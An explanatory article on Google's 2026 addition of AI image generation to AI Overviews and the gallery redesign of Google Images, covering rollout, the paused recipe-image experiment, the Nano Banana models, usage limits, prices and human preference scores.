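# AI image generation in Google Search and the 2026 redesign of Google Images

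## The July 2026 announcement and the products it changed

On 14 July 2026 Google announced two changes to how its search engine handles pictures. AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at or near the top of some results pages, would start generating images for users who ask for them. Google Images, the company's search service for pictures on the web, would get a new front page with a browsable gallery that shows signed-in users pictures before they search. Brad Kellett, a senior engineering director for Search, described both changes in *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*, a blog post for the 25th birthday of Google Images, which opened in July 2001. He wrote that both would roll out "over the coming weeks" (Kellett, 2026).

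Google had promised a rollout but had not committed to a firm launch date for either change, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Image Generation To AI Overviews, Revamps Images* pointed out on the day of the announcement. By mid-August, Google had stopped what it called a small experiment with AI-made pictures in AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026).

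### AI Overviews and AI Mode

An AI Overview appears above the list of links in Google's search results. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, writes the overview from web pages and links to them. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes how this works. As well as the query as typed, Google's system runs several related searches on different parts of the topic, a technique Google calls "query fan-out", and combines the results into a single text. While the models write, they also look for more supporting pages, so an overview can link to a wider set of pages than the ten ordinary results below it.

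Many searches produce no AI overview. Google shows one when its systems determine that generative AI would be especially helpful, according to its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Its documentation for advertisers describes these as searches with no single right answer. Rijo cites a measurement by the marketing software firm Semrush that found overviews on about 13% of results pages, a share that has since risen more in some subjects than in others. Users cannot turn overviews off, but after a search they can select the "Web" filter to see only text links.

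AI Mode is the separate, conversational part of Google Search. A user opens it with a button near the search bar or at its own web address, then asks a question by typing, speaking or uploading a picture. AI Mode also uses query fan-out, and the user can keep asking follow-up questions. On a phone, someone reading an AI Overview can expand it and type a follow-up, which opens AI Mode with the original search carried over.

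Eight days after Kellett's post, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that Google had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into "one seamless Search experience" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By November, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) was describing AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search as products that were merging. The distinction still matters for understanding the July announcement because people could already create images in AI Mode, and Kellett announced that they would be able to do so from an ordinary results page.

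That page has a very large audience. AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly active users in May 2026 and AI Mode had passed 1 billion, according to Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, the transcript of a speech at Google's annual developer conference. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* still gave the same two figures in October, dated to June. Google has not disclosed how far the audiences overlap, so adding the figures would count many people twice. They probably also measure different things, because people have to choose AI Mode, at least by clicking on it, whereas AI Overviews appear without being requested. The larger figure is therefore better evidence of how many people see AI Overviews than of how many prefer them, and neither figure shows how many people want pictures made for them.

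### Nano Banana

Nano Banana is Google's name for its family of Gemini models that generate and edit images. The original appeared in the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, in August 2025. On 13 October, Google brought it to Search and to NotebookLM, its tool for working with documents. By then, users had made more than 5 billion images with it. A more capable version, Nano Banana Pro, followed in November. These dates come from PPC Land's *Google brings image generation into AI Overviews as Google Images turns 25* (2026). By May 2026, the total had passed 50 billion images, according to Pichai.

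Kellett's post described the model for AI Overviews only as "our latest Nano Banana model." Li's *Google Images marks 25 years with personalized homepage redesign* identified it as Nano Banana 2 Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in the family, which Google had released two weeks earlier.

Google illustrated the feature with two sample searches, which Search Engine Journal reproduced. In one, a user asks Google to visualize a room in a nautical style and receives a generated bedroom, along with follow-up questions for refining the design. The other asks for a visual that compares two options side by side. A comparison can be factually wrong, whereas the bedroom only has to look plausible and appealing. Elizabeth Reid, the Google vice president then speaking for Search, leaned towards the explanatory use. PPC Land reports that she described users asking for a visual on the fly when the exact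 image needed to explain an idea does not exist.

Google had already added image creation to Search in October 2023, as part of an opt-in experiment called Search Generative Experience. The experiment had begun that May, and it reached the general public in the United States a year later as AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative Experience Can Create Images & Text* (2023) describes most of a day of failed attempts to generate a picture, and is illustrated with an image from Adobe's generator instead.

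### How image search got here

Kellett presented both July changes as the continuation of 25 years of work on visual search. The history of what users have to supply and what Google gives back helps show how far that is true.

Google traces Google Images to the green Versace gown Jennifer Lopez wore to the Grammy Awards in 2000. So many people searched for photographs of it that it became Google's most popular query, but they got ten blue links "but no green dress", according to the company's *Thank you for 25 years of curiosity*. Its engineers then worked on ways to index images alongside web pages, and Google Images opened in July 2001, letting users type words and get pictures back. This is Google's account of its own history, and Ars Technica's *Google revamps image search for its 25th anniversary* (2026) attributes it to the company.

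Pictures are hard to describe in words, and much of the later history consists of ways to reduce the need to do so. A search for "bow" in 2009 might return a mix of hair ribbons and archery equipment. With Similar Images, launched that year, the user could click one result to get more pictures like it, without writing a better query. Search by Image, in 2011, accepted a picture from outside Google. The user uploaded a file or pasted in its web address, and Google returned the original source, other places where the picture appeared, or pictures that looked like it.

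Google Lens came to Search in 2018 and let users search with a phone's camera. They could point the phone at an object to identify it, translate any text on it or find a link to buy it, so visual searches often returned information or links instead of pictures.

Multisearch, added to Lens in 2022, let people combine a photograph with words. Kellett gives the example of a sleek dining table seen on social media. The user submits the picture, types "coffee table", and gets coffee tables in a similar style. The query needs both parts because the words don't specify a style and the photograph shows the wrong piece of furniture. Circle to Search, introduced in 2024, removed the need to take or save a picture. On an Android phone, the user circles, scribbles on or taps anything on the screen and gets information about it without switching apps. Google says it is on more than 580 million devices.

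In 2025 Google connected Lens to AI Mode, which let users supply a picture with a full question about it and get a written answer with links. To produce the answer, Google applies the fan-out idea to images. The system identifies the main subject of a photograph, along with secondary objects and small details, then runs many searches in the background, dozens by Kellett's account. A related feature, Search Live, uses a live camera feed and a spoken conversation instead of a still picture and a typed question.

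AI Mode also began to answer with images that September. A user could describe a mood for a bedroom, or ask for "barrel jeans that aren't too baggy", and receive a grid of images or products to narrow down through conversation. Every image linked to its source, according to Stein and Rincon (2025) in *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually*. Google made smaller additions in 2026. Circle to Search became able to handle several objects in a scene at once, which helps when shopping for a whole outfit, and the main search box gained a plus icon for uploading one or more images and asking about them.

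Over those years, Google added ways to search beyond typing words, including clicking a result, uploading a file, using a camera and touching a screen. It still responded with things it had found, or text about them, and any pictures it showed already existed. That changed when Google began generating pictures in response to requests, first in the 2023 experiment and then with Nano Banana in October 2025. Kellett's list of milestones, which runs from the green dress to the new search box, omits both dates and includes only tools for finding and identifying things. This makes image generation look like a more natural next step than it was.

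### A picture made, a picture found

The gallery also departs from that history by showing pictures without a query. Until the redesign, the Google Images front page was a search bar on a nearly empty screen. *Google Images Gets Biggest Redesign In 25 Years With New AI Tools* (Sweezy, 2026) ranks the new page as the service's largest overhaul. Signed-in users now see a stream of pictures before they type anything. Google draws the pictures from across the web, updates them in real time and fits them to what it takes the user's interests to be.

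Users can save pictures they like to Collections, an existing Google feature for keeping pictures and links in named groups. Each collection then appears as a tab above the gallery, so someone planning a kitchen can return to the kitchen pictures they saved. Gizmodo's *Google Images Is Trying to Be Pinterest* (2026) likens these collections to the boards on Pinterest, a site where people browse and save pictures for ideas. The idea predates the July announcement. In November 2025, Google's phone app gained an Images tab for curating pictures from the internet, as PetaPixel's *Google App Gets Images Tab That Lets Users Curate Photos* (2025) reported.

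Google announced the two changes in the same blog post, but they do nearly opposite things. The gallery recommends pictures already on web pages and suits users who have no particular picture in mind. Image generation suits users who want a picture too specific to find online, and it produces a new file with no source page to visit. The difference matters to anyone who makes or publishes pictures, because a recommendation can send visitors to the source.

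The gallery shows images already on the web, but some of them could quite possibly be AI-generated pictures that someone else made earlier. When AI Mode began showing visual results in 2025, a Google spokesperson told Search Engine Journal that the company's systems did not explicitly distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images. Kellett does not mention a filter for AI-generated images in the post about the gallery.

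### Where and for whom

Kellett's post attached different conditions to each change.

| | Image generation in AI Overviews | Gallery homepage of Google Images |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Not stated | Desktop |
| Language | English | English |
| Region | Wherever AI Mode already supports image creation | United States |
| Sign-in | Not stated | Google Account required |

The regions where image generation is available depend on the list for another product, AI Mode. Google's help page *Create and edit images in AI Mode* lists more than 150 countries and territories, including the United States, India, Brazil, Japan and Nigeria, but no European country. AI Mode itself operates in Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom, so a user in London can have a conversation with Google Search about a picture but, going by this list, cannot create one there. Language also limits access, since AI Mode supports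 image creation in 18 languages and Kellett promised the AI Overviews version in English only.

Windows Report's *Google Search Adds Image Creation Through AI Mode on Desktop* reports that its tester had to sign in to create images in AI Mode. Google may well have planned the same requirement for AI Overviews, but this is the best available evidence and it is indirect. Kellett mentioned signing in only for the gallery.

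## How a search produces a new image, and who can make one

People use the image generator Google announced in July by typing a request for a picture into the ordinary search box. The picture appears in the AI Overview above the links. Kellett promised that a text prompt would become a custom visual "made completely from scratch", but Google's announcement said little about the steps in between. A Google executive later explained one step in a post on X, and users' screenshots give clues to others. Barry Schwartz, a journalist who runs Search Engine Roundtable and writes for Search Engine Land, published most of those screenshots.

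### From a typed request to a picture

When someone types "draw a bedroom in a nautical style", Google has to decide whether to show an AI Overview, as it does for every search, and whether to put a new picture in it. Failed requests are the best evidence that these decisions are separate. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews AI-Generated Images Coming Back*, described asking for pictures in several browsers that November. He got a picture in some, but in others he got an AI Overview with the sentence "I cannot generate images directly." Google had evidently judged those requests suitable for an overview even though it made no picture. The model writing the overview may not have had access to an image generator in those browsers, but its sentence is weak evidence of this because language models are often wrong about their own abilities.

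Once Google recognizes an image request, it passes the job to a Nano Banana model. In July that was Nano Banana 2 Lite, which takes roughly four seconds per picture, according to Sweezy. Kellett did not explain what the image model receives. Gemini could forward the user's words unchanged or first expand them into a longer description, and it could add facts from the web pages behind the overview. Those facts would make little difference to a picture of a bedroom but would matter much more for Google's other sample request, a visual comparing two options. Without them, the model would have to rely on what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date.

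The picture then appears in the overview, as shown in a Google demonstration video that Schwartz reproduced in July in *Google AI Overviews will let you create image*. The sample bedroom came with follow-up questions for refining the design, but Kellett did not say where users would refine it. On a phone, typing a follow-up under an AI Overview opens AI Mode, so asking for darker wood or a larger window probably does too.

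On 8 December 2026, Google's *Create and edit images in Search with Nano Banana 3* advertised "precise step-by-step editing" in Search. Google uses "Search" for both AI Mode and the ordinary results page, so this wording does not show that people can edit a picture without leaving the overview.

### What counts as asking for an image

The July feature "only triggers when users explicitly ask to generate an image", Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, wrote in an August post on X that Schwartz quoted in *Google Search pauses AI-generated images within AI Overviews*. Under this rule, a search for "nautical bedroom" should bring up existing photographs and links, and "generate a nautical bedroom" should bring up a new picture.

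Many requests fall between those two. Google's own example asked it to visualize a room, a request that a page of good photographs could also meet. When people describe the mood of a bedroom, AI Mode already shows them pictures from the web. If Google's samples are typical, "explicitly" has to cover requests that don't use the word "generate", and some system has to judge which wordings qualify. Stein did not list them. He was also writing to distinguish the July feature from an experiment that had just angered a recipe publisher, so his sentence is better read as a description of the intended behavior than as a technical specification.

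One clear benefit of the rule is that people who ask Google to draw something know the result is a drawing made for them. If a picture appears without a request, they may take it for a photograph or for the work of a website cited beside it.

### The "Create Images" route in AI Mode

Google has documented the AI Mode route much more fully. On a computer, the user opens AI Mode, clicks an icon in the "Ask anything" bar and chooses "Create Images". They then describe the picture they want or pick a suggested prompt. To change the result, they describe the edit in the same bar or choose a suggested one. According to Google's help page, they can also upload and edit a picture of their own.

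Besides the homepage button and the web address, people can open AI Mode from the home screen of the Google app, according to Google. In Chrome, an AI Mode button may also appear in the address bar of a new tab, according to Windows Report. Windows Report's Chrome instructions leave out the sign-in step, perhaps because many people are already signed in there.

The main difference between the two routes is that AI Mode users pick a tool before writing anything, so Google does not have to work out from the wording whether they want a new picture.

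| Step | In an AI Overview | Evidence for the AI Overview step | In AI Mode, by Google's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the request | Type it in the search box | Google's announcement and users' screenshots | Choose "Create Images", then type a description or pick a suggested one |
| Recognize an image request | Google judges the wording | Stein's post on X | The user has already chosen the tool |
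| Show the picture | It appears in the overview | Google's video and users' screenshots | It appears in the conversation |
| Edit the picture | Ask a follow-up, probably in AI Mode | Inference from Google's sample and from how other follow-ups work | Describe the change or pick a suggested edit |
| Start from one's own picture | Not part of the July announcement | Kellett mentioned only text prompts | Upload the picture |

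AI Mode also had a second image tool, at least until June 2026. Users could select "Thinking with 3 Pro" from a menu and then "Create Images Pro", which used the more capable Nano Banana Pro. Google recommended it for infographics and diagrams, where wrong facts or garbled labels do the most harm. The AI Overviews feature launched with what was nominally the family's fastest and cheapest model, even though one of Google's two sample requests was for this kind of explanatory visual.

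### Earlier image generators in Search

Google's first image generator in Search, a 2023 experiment, also took requests through the main search box. Selected users typed a description and typically received up to four pictures to choose from, according to Dataconomy (2023).

Google brought Nano Banana to Search in October 2025 through labelled tools. Raisinghani (2025), a product manager at Google DeepMind, announced that one was a Create mode in Lens, which users opened in the Google app on Android or iOS. A banana icon marked the mode. PetaPixel's *You Can Now Edit Photos in Google Search With Nano Banana* (2025) describes how users took a photo and typed how the model should transform it. They could also choose an existing picture.

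People without a photo could use the "Create image" tool in AI Mode. Google's *How to edit images with Nano Banana in Search* suggested continuing the conversation afterwards. Someone who had generated an image of a coat or a dresser could ask AI Mode where to buy something similar, using the image to search for real products much as people had used uploaded photographs since 2011. Google began rolling out image editing in both products in English in the United States and India.

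Schwartz's later article, *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search* (2026), gives a slightly different chronology, dating Nano Banana's arrival in Lens to October 2025 and its expansion to AI Mode to that December. However, Google's guide shows that AI Mode could already create images in October. The December change was an expansion of Nano Banana Pro to paying subscribers in nearly 120 countries, reported in Android Central's *Google expands Gemini 3 and Nano Banana Pro availability for AI Mode*. Android Central's *Nano Banana 2 is now Google's default image generation model* reports that a newer model, Nano Banana 2, later became the default in both AI Mode and Lens.

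In August 2026, Google confirmed a limited test of three new buttons under its homepage search box, labelled "create images", "ask about files" and "brainstorm". In *Google confirms testing new buttons on home page*, Schwartz (2026) saw them as a way to steer people to AI features. By 6 October, the Google app had a banana icon under its search box, and Stein told users to tap it to try Nano Banana 2.1 in AI Mode.

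Buttons like these address a weakness of the AI Overviews feature. Nothing in an empty search box shows that Google can generate images, so people have to guess. In November, some people who guessed correctly would have read that Google couldn't do it.

### The recipe experiment of August 2026

On Friday 14 August, a month after the announcement, Search Engine Roundtable reported what looked like the start of the rollout. The recipe publisher Inspired Taste had been updating its spaghetti squash recipe and had searched for its own site on Google. It found an AI Overview illustrated with what it called "AI step cartoons". The pictures, which Inspired Taste had not asked Google to make, summarized how to cook the dish, from preparation to the finished plate.

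The publishers objected most strongly to Google replacing them with what they considered a crude summary. They buy groceries to test their recipes, photograph and film the cooking, and answer visitors' questions. They also called the generated cartoons "extremely oversimplified". Cutting a spaghetti squash can be dangerous, so their page has a section and a video on doing it safely, and it explains how to add flavor with herbs and speed up the cooking in a microwave. Because an AI Overview cites websites, they also worried that searchers would think one of those sites had drawn the pictures.

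Inspired Taste makes its money from visitors, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its objections about safety and authorship would still hold if the cartoons had not reduced its traffic. Schwartz also worried about traffic and added that people might follow such a recipe incorrectly.

Google dropped the experiment on Monday 17 August. "This was a small experiment we're no longer running," Stein wrote, adding that it was not the Nano Banana feature from July. Schwartz updated the Search Engine Roundtable article, which had treated the two as the same thing.

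The published examples all come from recipe searches. Stein did not say how many people had seen the pictures, whether Google had tried them on other subjects, or which model generated them. His remark distinguishes the experiment from the July feature, but both could have used a Nano Banana model.

Two days later, another kind of generated visual began to reach AI Overviews. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* that it came from Google's "generative UI", which builds custom layouts and interactive tools and had launched in AI Mode the year before. Custom graphics that have appeared in AI Overviews since then may therefore have come from this system rather than from Nano Banana.

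Users cannot switch AI Overviews off. Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, described Google keeping to that policy in November, even for schools that wanted a search engine without AI. Stein's trigger rule is therefore the main thing that keeps generated pictures away from people who do not want them.

### The November sightings

On 13 November Schwartz reported that AI-generated images had returned to AI Overviews for some searchers. Derek Hobson had posted an example on LinkedIn, a picture of the search marketer Wil Reynolds. Schwartz tried a similar request and thought his own result looked more like Reynolds. He also found that the feature worked in some of his browsers but not in others.

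Judging by Stein's distinction, which Schwartz quoted in his article, the November sightings fit the July feature much better than the test Google paused in August, although Schwartz described them as the return of that test. Hobson and Schwartz had both asked Google for a picture, which is what triggers the July feature. The August cartoons had appeared for people who were looking up a recipe, and none of the November examples involved recipes or unrequested pictures.

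People understandably confused the two, because both put AI-made pictures in the same part of the results page and the experiment began just when they were expecting the rollout. Schwartz's own articles are inconsistent about this. In October he wrote that Google had brought Nano Banana to AI Overviews in July, and he doubted only that AI Overviews had moved to version 2.1. He did not mention a pause, but five weeks later he wrote that the feature was coming back.

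It is less clear why it worked in only some browsers. Google often releases features to a fraction of users at first, and Kellett had announced a gradual rollout. The browsers may have been signed in to different accounts, or to none. Schwartz suspected a connection with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a new model that Google had just brought to Search. These explanations are compatible, since Google could have given the same users both the new model and the image generator.

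### Whether Google withdrew the July feature

Google is not known to have withdrawn the July feature. Stein mentioned stopping only the recipe experiment, and in the same post he described the July feature in the present tense, saying it "only triggers" on request. Earlier that summer, Google had pulled an AI satellite image generator from Google Earth and publicly announced the removal a day after the tool's launch (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*). It made no comparable announcement about image generation in AI Overviews.

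The date the feature first reached the public is less clear. Google's own video was the only example in Schwartz's July report, and the August pictures came from the experiment. His October article showed image creation in the Google app and AI Mode. The first pictures he published of a user's own request working in an AI Overview date from November, four months after Google had promised a rollout within weeks. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) lists image generation in AI Overviews only as an announcement, so it does not establish the date.

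Google may therefore have released the feature very slowly, or it may have released it, switched it off without announcing it, and then switched it on again. A slow release is the simpler explanation, but these reports would look much the same if a few people had access in July and lost it in August.

On December 8, Google released Nano Banana 3 and told Schwartz that the model would power all image creation and editing queries in Search, which makes a lasting withdrawal unlikely. *Nano Banana 3 In Google Search, AI Mode & Google Lens* (Schwartz, 2026) listed Google Search, AI Mode and Lens as separate places where the model was available. If "Google Search" there means the ordinary results page, people can create images on it without opening AI Mode. In its statement, Google did not mention AI Overviews by name or say whether image creation would now work in the browsers where Schwartz had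 been refused in November.

The December statement also covered editing, which Kellett's announcement did not. Google promised better results over several rounds of changes, which earlier models often handled poorly. Keverenge (2026) explained in *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing* that changing one small detail could alter parts of a picture the user already liked.

### Age and daily limits

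Only people aged 18 or over can create images in AI Mode. Younger people seem to be able to use AI Mode's other features, since Google explains how to manage its settings on supervised children's accounts. According to Keverenge, Google applies the same age limit to Nano Banana 3 in the Gemini app.

Kellett gave no minimum age for the AI Overviews version. AI Mode's age limit probably applies there too, since it would be odd for Google to let a 15-year-old make a picture on the results page but not in AI Mode. The limit would be harder to enforce, though, because people can use Google Search without an account, and Google then has much less information about their age.

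In AI Mode, the number of images a person can make in 24 hours depends on whether they pay for one of Google's AI subscriptions. The limits in June 2026 were:

- 20 images without a subscription
- 50 with Google AI Plus
- 100 with Google AI Pro
- 1,000 with Google AI Ultra

Someone who reaches the limit can wait for it to reset or buy a larger plan. Google warns that the limits may change with demand and capacity. Nano Banana Pro had a separate daily limit, which the help page did not specify. The model was open to adults in the United States, while users in other supported countries needed a Pro or Ultra subscription.

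Google presents these figures as limits for AI Mode, and its help page does not mention AI Overviews. Pictures made on the results page could count towards the same daily total, have their own total or have no fixed limit. A shared total would make sense because Google is merging the two products, and it would stop people from getting around the AI Mode limit by returning to the search box. Google would need to identify users to apply a shared total, which is another reason to expect that they have to sign in.

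The feature is free, as the title of Tom's Guide's *Google Search will let you create AI images for free soon* indicates, and in December Google again told Schwartz that it required no subscription. It may still limit how many images people can make, since AI Mode is also free but limits non-subscribers to 20 images.

### Countries

In June 2026, AI Mode's country list left out every European Union member state, as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Turkey and Russia. The same list applies to the AI Overviews feature.

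The gaps in availability look more like caution about particular governments or legal systems than a technical restriction, though Google does not explain them on its help page. Language is not the reason, because AI Mode accepted image prompts in Dutch, French, Portuguese and Spanish, and image creation was available in Suriname, Senegal, Brazil and Mexico but not in the European countries those languages came from. Distance from Europe does not explain the gaps either, since the list of supported places included American territories such as Guam and Puerto Rico, and Australia's Norfolk Island, but left out Bermuda, Greenland and French Polynesia, which belong to Britain, Denmark and France. EU law cannot be the whole reason, because image creation was also unavailable in Turkey and Russia, where that law does not apply.

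The December announcement may have changed this. Google described Nano Banana 3 as available "globally" in Search, which, taken literally, would include Europe. But technology companies and journalists often use the word more loosely. A year earlier, Android Central had used it in a headline about the expansion of Nano Banana Pro to nearly 120 countries. Schwartz's report does not list countries, so it does not show whether people in Paris or Zurich can now generate images in Google Search.

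## The image model: how it works, what it costs and how well it performs

Nano Banana 2 Lite, which Li identified as the model used for the July feature, is officially called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image. It probably continued to generate images in AI Overviews until 8 December, when Google moved image creation in Search to Nano Banana 3.

### The Nano Banana family

Lite was the fourth model in the family. Google's launch post, *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash*, describes Nano Banana 2 as the all-rounder, Nano Banana Pro as the model for professional jobs where accuracy matters more than speed, and Lite as the model for making pictures in large numbers or almost in real time. Google called the original a legacy model and advised developers to replace it with Lite.

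Two more models followed before the end of the year.

| Model | Released | Google's description | Use in Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | August 2025 | Legacy model | Lens and AI Mode from October 2025 |
| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | For complex professional work | Optional tool in AI Mode |
| Nano Banana 2 | February 2026 | "Generalist workhorse" | AI Mode and Lens |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 30 June 2026 | Fastest and cheapest | AI Mode, then AI Overviews |
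| Nano Banana 2.1 | 6 October 2026 | Better visual design and more consistent subjects | AI Mode |
| Nano Banana 3 | 8 December 2026 | More precise control over edits | All image creation and editing |

Lite is also the best guess for the model behind the pictures that appeared in AI Overviews in November. Google is not known to have changed the image model when it brought Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search that month, and it can replace the language model without changing the image model. Nano Banana 2.1 is a likelier replacement for Lite, despite Schwartz's doubts about it in October.

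### From a prompt to a picture

Lite is a multimodal transformer, according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of small units called tokens and calculates, for each token, how much weight to give the others. This lets it connect "blue" with the door and "white" with the bedroom in the prompt "a white bedroom with a blue door".

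"Multimodal" means that the tokens can come from pictures as well as words. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a bedroom and types "make the door red". Software converts the sentence into text tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the photograph into image tokens. Both go into one sequence, so the network can relate the word "door" to the part of the photograph that shows the door. The network then produces image tokens for a new picture, and a final step turns those into pixels. If the user types a request without a photograph, the input contains only text tokens and the rest works the same way.

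Uploaded and generated pictures each take up 1,120 tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image (Nano Banana 2 Lite)* (2026). Lite's standard square picture is 1,024 pixels on each side, which averages roughly 936 pixels per token. The tokens can't simply be equal square tiles in a grid, because 1,120 is not a square number. The number of tokens does indicate how much detail the model has to work with. Google allows only 70 for each frame of an uploaded video, a sixteenth of what a still picture gets.

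Google does not explain in its documentation for Lite how the tokens become pixels. There are two common designs. In one, the network generates image tokens one after another, much as a language model generates words, and a decoder converts the finished set into a picture. In the other, called diffusion, a network starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the transformer's representation of the request. Some systems combine the two. Google's figures for tokens and prices are compatible with any of these designs.

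Google also withholds Lite's parameter count and details of its training data, as DeepLearning.AI's article points out. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough guide to a model's size and running costs. Without details of the training data, outsiders cannot tell whose pictures Lite learned from. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), describes the model's abilities and limits. For architecture and training data, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the language model that Google built the image model on.

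According to the card, Google trained Lite on its own AI chips, using methods that included reinforcement learning from human and "critic" feedback, which means rewarding the model for outputs that people or, presumably, another model rated highly. Lite's knowledge stops at January 2025, 17 months before its release.

Developers can also have Lite "think", or generate intermediate reasoning, before it draws. For a picture comparing two bicycles, the model could use this step to choose which features to compare and where to put the labels. Google's developer page *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite image* (2026) lists two thinking settings, minimal and high. Google has not disclosed which one it used for Search, but it may well have chosen minimal, because more thinking generally means a longer wait and people expect search results at once.

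### What a picture costs

Google charges developers by the token. A standard picture from Lite costs $0.0336, according to TechSpot, and it uses 1,120 output tokens, so the rate is $30 per million tokens:

1,120 × $30 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0336

A thousand pictures cost $33.60. Developers who submit requests in batches pay half as much, or $0.0168 per picture. Google charges separately for the input, including the prompt and any pictures the user uploads.

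Some early reports understated the model's price by a factor of about a thousand. The Next Web's *Google releases Nano Banana 2 Lite* gave it as "under four cents per thousand images". The mistake probably comes from Google's launch post, which rounds the price to "$0.034 per 1K image". "1K" refers to the resolution, about a thousand pixels on each side, not the number of images. TechSpot made the same mistake and later corrected it.

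In June, AI Mode allowed people without a subscription 20 pictures a day, which would cost $0.67 at the developer price. The full allowance of 1,000 a day on the most expensive plan would cost $33.60. Google's own costs are different, and it does not publish them. It runs the model on its own chips and could be selling access to developers at a profit or a loss.

The prices still help explain why Google would choose a cheap model for a page with so many visitors. If 1% of the 2.5 billion people who see AI Overviews each month asked for a single picture, the 25 million pictures would cost $840,000 with Lite at developer prices. Nano Banana Pro costs about ten cents more per picture, according to DeepLearning.AI, and would bring the monthly total to around $3.3 million.

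### How long a picture takes

Google has published two different speeds for Lite. Its launch post promised a picture in four seconds, while its developer page lists "sub-2 second end-to-end latency" among the model's key capabilities. "End-to-end" normally means the whole wait from sending a request to receiving the result, so the shorter time probably doesn't leave out part of the process.

The developer page's introduction describes Google as "targeting" a time below two seconds, so that figure may have been a design goal that was later included in a list of features. The two figures could also reflect different thinking settings or server loads. Four seconds is the safer figure because Google gave it as the time Lite takes to deliver a picture from a text prompt.

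One customer measured Lite as about 2.7 times faster than Nano Banana 2, according to a quote on Google DeepMind's product page for Lite. The customer, Max Child, runs Weekend, which makes a voice-controlled television game. If Lite takes four seconds, Nano Banana 2 would take about 11. Child is hardly a neutral source, since Google chose to quote him, but the comparison shows what Google stood to gain by using Lite, because many people who would wait four seconds for a picture on a results page would not wait 11.

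People using AI Overviews may have waited longer than either published figure, because Google's system also has to recognize the request and write the overview's text. Google has not given a time for the whole process.

Google's documents also differ on how much input Lite accepts. Google DeepMind's model card lists a limit of a million tokens, whereas both developer pages list 65,536. The difference would rarely matter to someone asking for a picture of a bedroom, but it is a reason not to treat any single figure in the documentation as exact.

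### How people rated the pictures

Google DeepMind tested Lite mainly by showing people pictures side by side, made by two models from the same prompt, and asking them to pick the better one. A formula that originated in chess converts the wins and losses from many comparisons into an Elo score for each model. A score is meaningful only relative to another model's score, and the gap between the two predicts how often people will prefer one model's pictures to the other's.

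The table shows scores for five of the 13 kinds of task in the model card, with margins of error between 5 and 16 points. The last column is OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which the card lists as "GPT 2" and which Google DeepMind tested on its low setting.

| Task | Lite, no thinking | Lite, thinking | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | Original Nano Banana | GPT-Image-2, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
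| General text-to-image | 1055 | 1059 | 1080 | 1018 | 929 | 1122 |
| Visual design | 1027 | 1047 | 1066 | 1009 | 919 | 1150 |
| General editing | 954 | 983 | 1062 | 1054 | 893 | 1122 |
| Text editing | 968 | 961 | 1107 | 1076 | 823 | 1178 |
| Editing with several characters | 1034 | 1020 | 1103 | 1135 | 802 | 1122 |

"Text-to-image" means making a picture from a written prompt alone, which is what Google announced for AI Overviews. On this task, Lite without thinking scored 1055 and GPT-Image-2 scored 1122. The standard Elo formula turns the gap of 67 points into an expected preference rate for Lite:

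1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1122 − 1055) ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.40

People should therefore prefer Lite's picture about 40% of the time. By the same calculation, they should prefer it to Nano Banana 2's about 46% of the time and to the original Nano Banana's about 67% of the time. So Google gave up little image quality by choosing Lite over Nano Banana 2 for simple requests. Someone who saw only one generated picture of a bedroom would be unlikely to notice the difference.

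Lite beat Nano Banana Pro on this task, although Pro costs about four times as much. But Pro scored higher than Lite on all ten of the card's editing tasks.

Lite did especially badly at editing text inside a picture, such as changing the headline on a poster. It scored 961 with thinking, against 1107 for Nano Banana 2, so people would probably choose Lite's version only about 30% of the time. That was still much better than the original model's 823. This matters because Google's demonstration for AI Overviews included follow-up questions for refining the picture. Users could get a first picture nearly as good as Nano Banana 2's, but noticeably worse results when they ask for corrections.

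Thinking raised the model's score by 29 points in general editing and by 20 in visual design, which covers work such as posters and layouts. In general text-to-image the gain was only 4 points, well within the margin of error. The text editing score was 7 points lower with thinking, but that difference is also too small to mean much. So Google could have switched thinking off for an ordinary picture of a room and lost almost nothing.

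Google DeepMind ran these comparisons itself and chose the prompts, the competitors and their settings. The votes also measure what people like, and a rater may well prefer an attractive chart with a wrong number to a plain one that is correct. Google DeepMind lists an automated test of factual accuracy among its methods, but the card gives no score for it. The card also omits results from the comparisons of longer conversations, in which a user asks for a series of changes.

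Arena, a website where members of the public vote on the outputs of competing models, provides some independent evidence. DeepLearning.AI reported that by 10 July 2026 Lite was fifth on Arena's text-to-image ranking with a score of 1,250. Nano Banana Pro had 1,245, which supports Google's finding that people like Lite's pictures at least as much as Pro's. GPT-Image-2 led with 1,386. Its 136-point lead over Lite implies that people would choose Lite's picture over GPT-Image-2's 31% of the time, and is about twice the gap in Google's card. Google tested GPT-Image-2 on its low setting, which may explain much of the difference between the two gaps, though the prompts and voters also differed.

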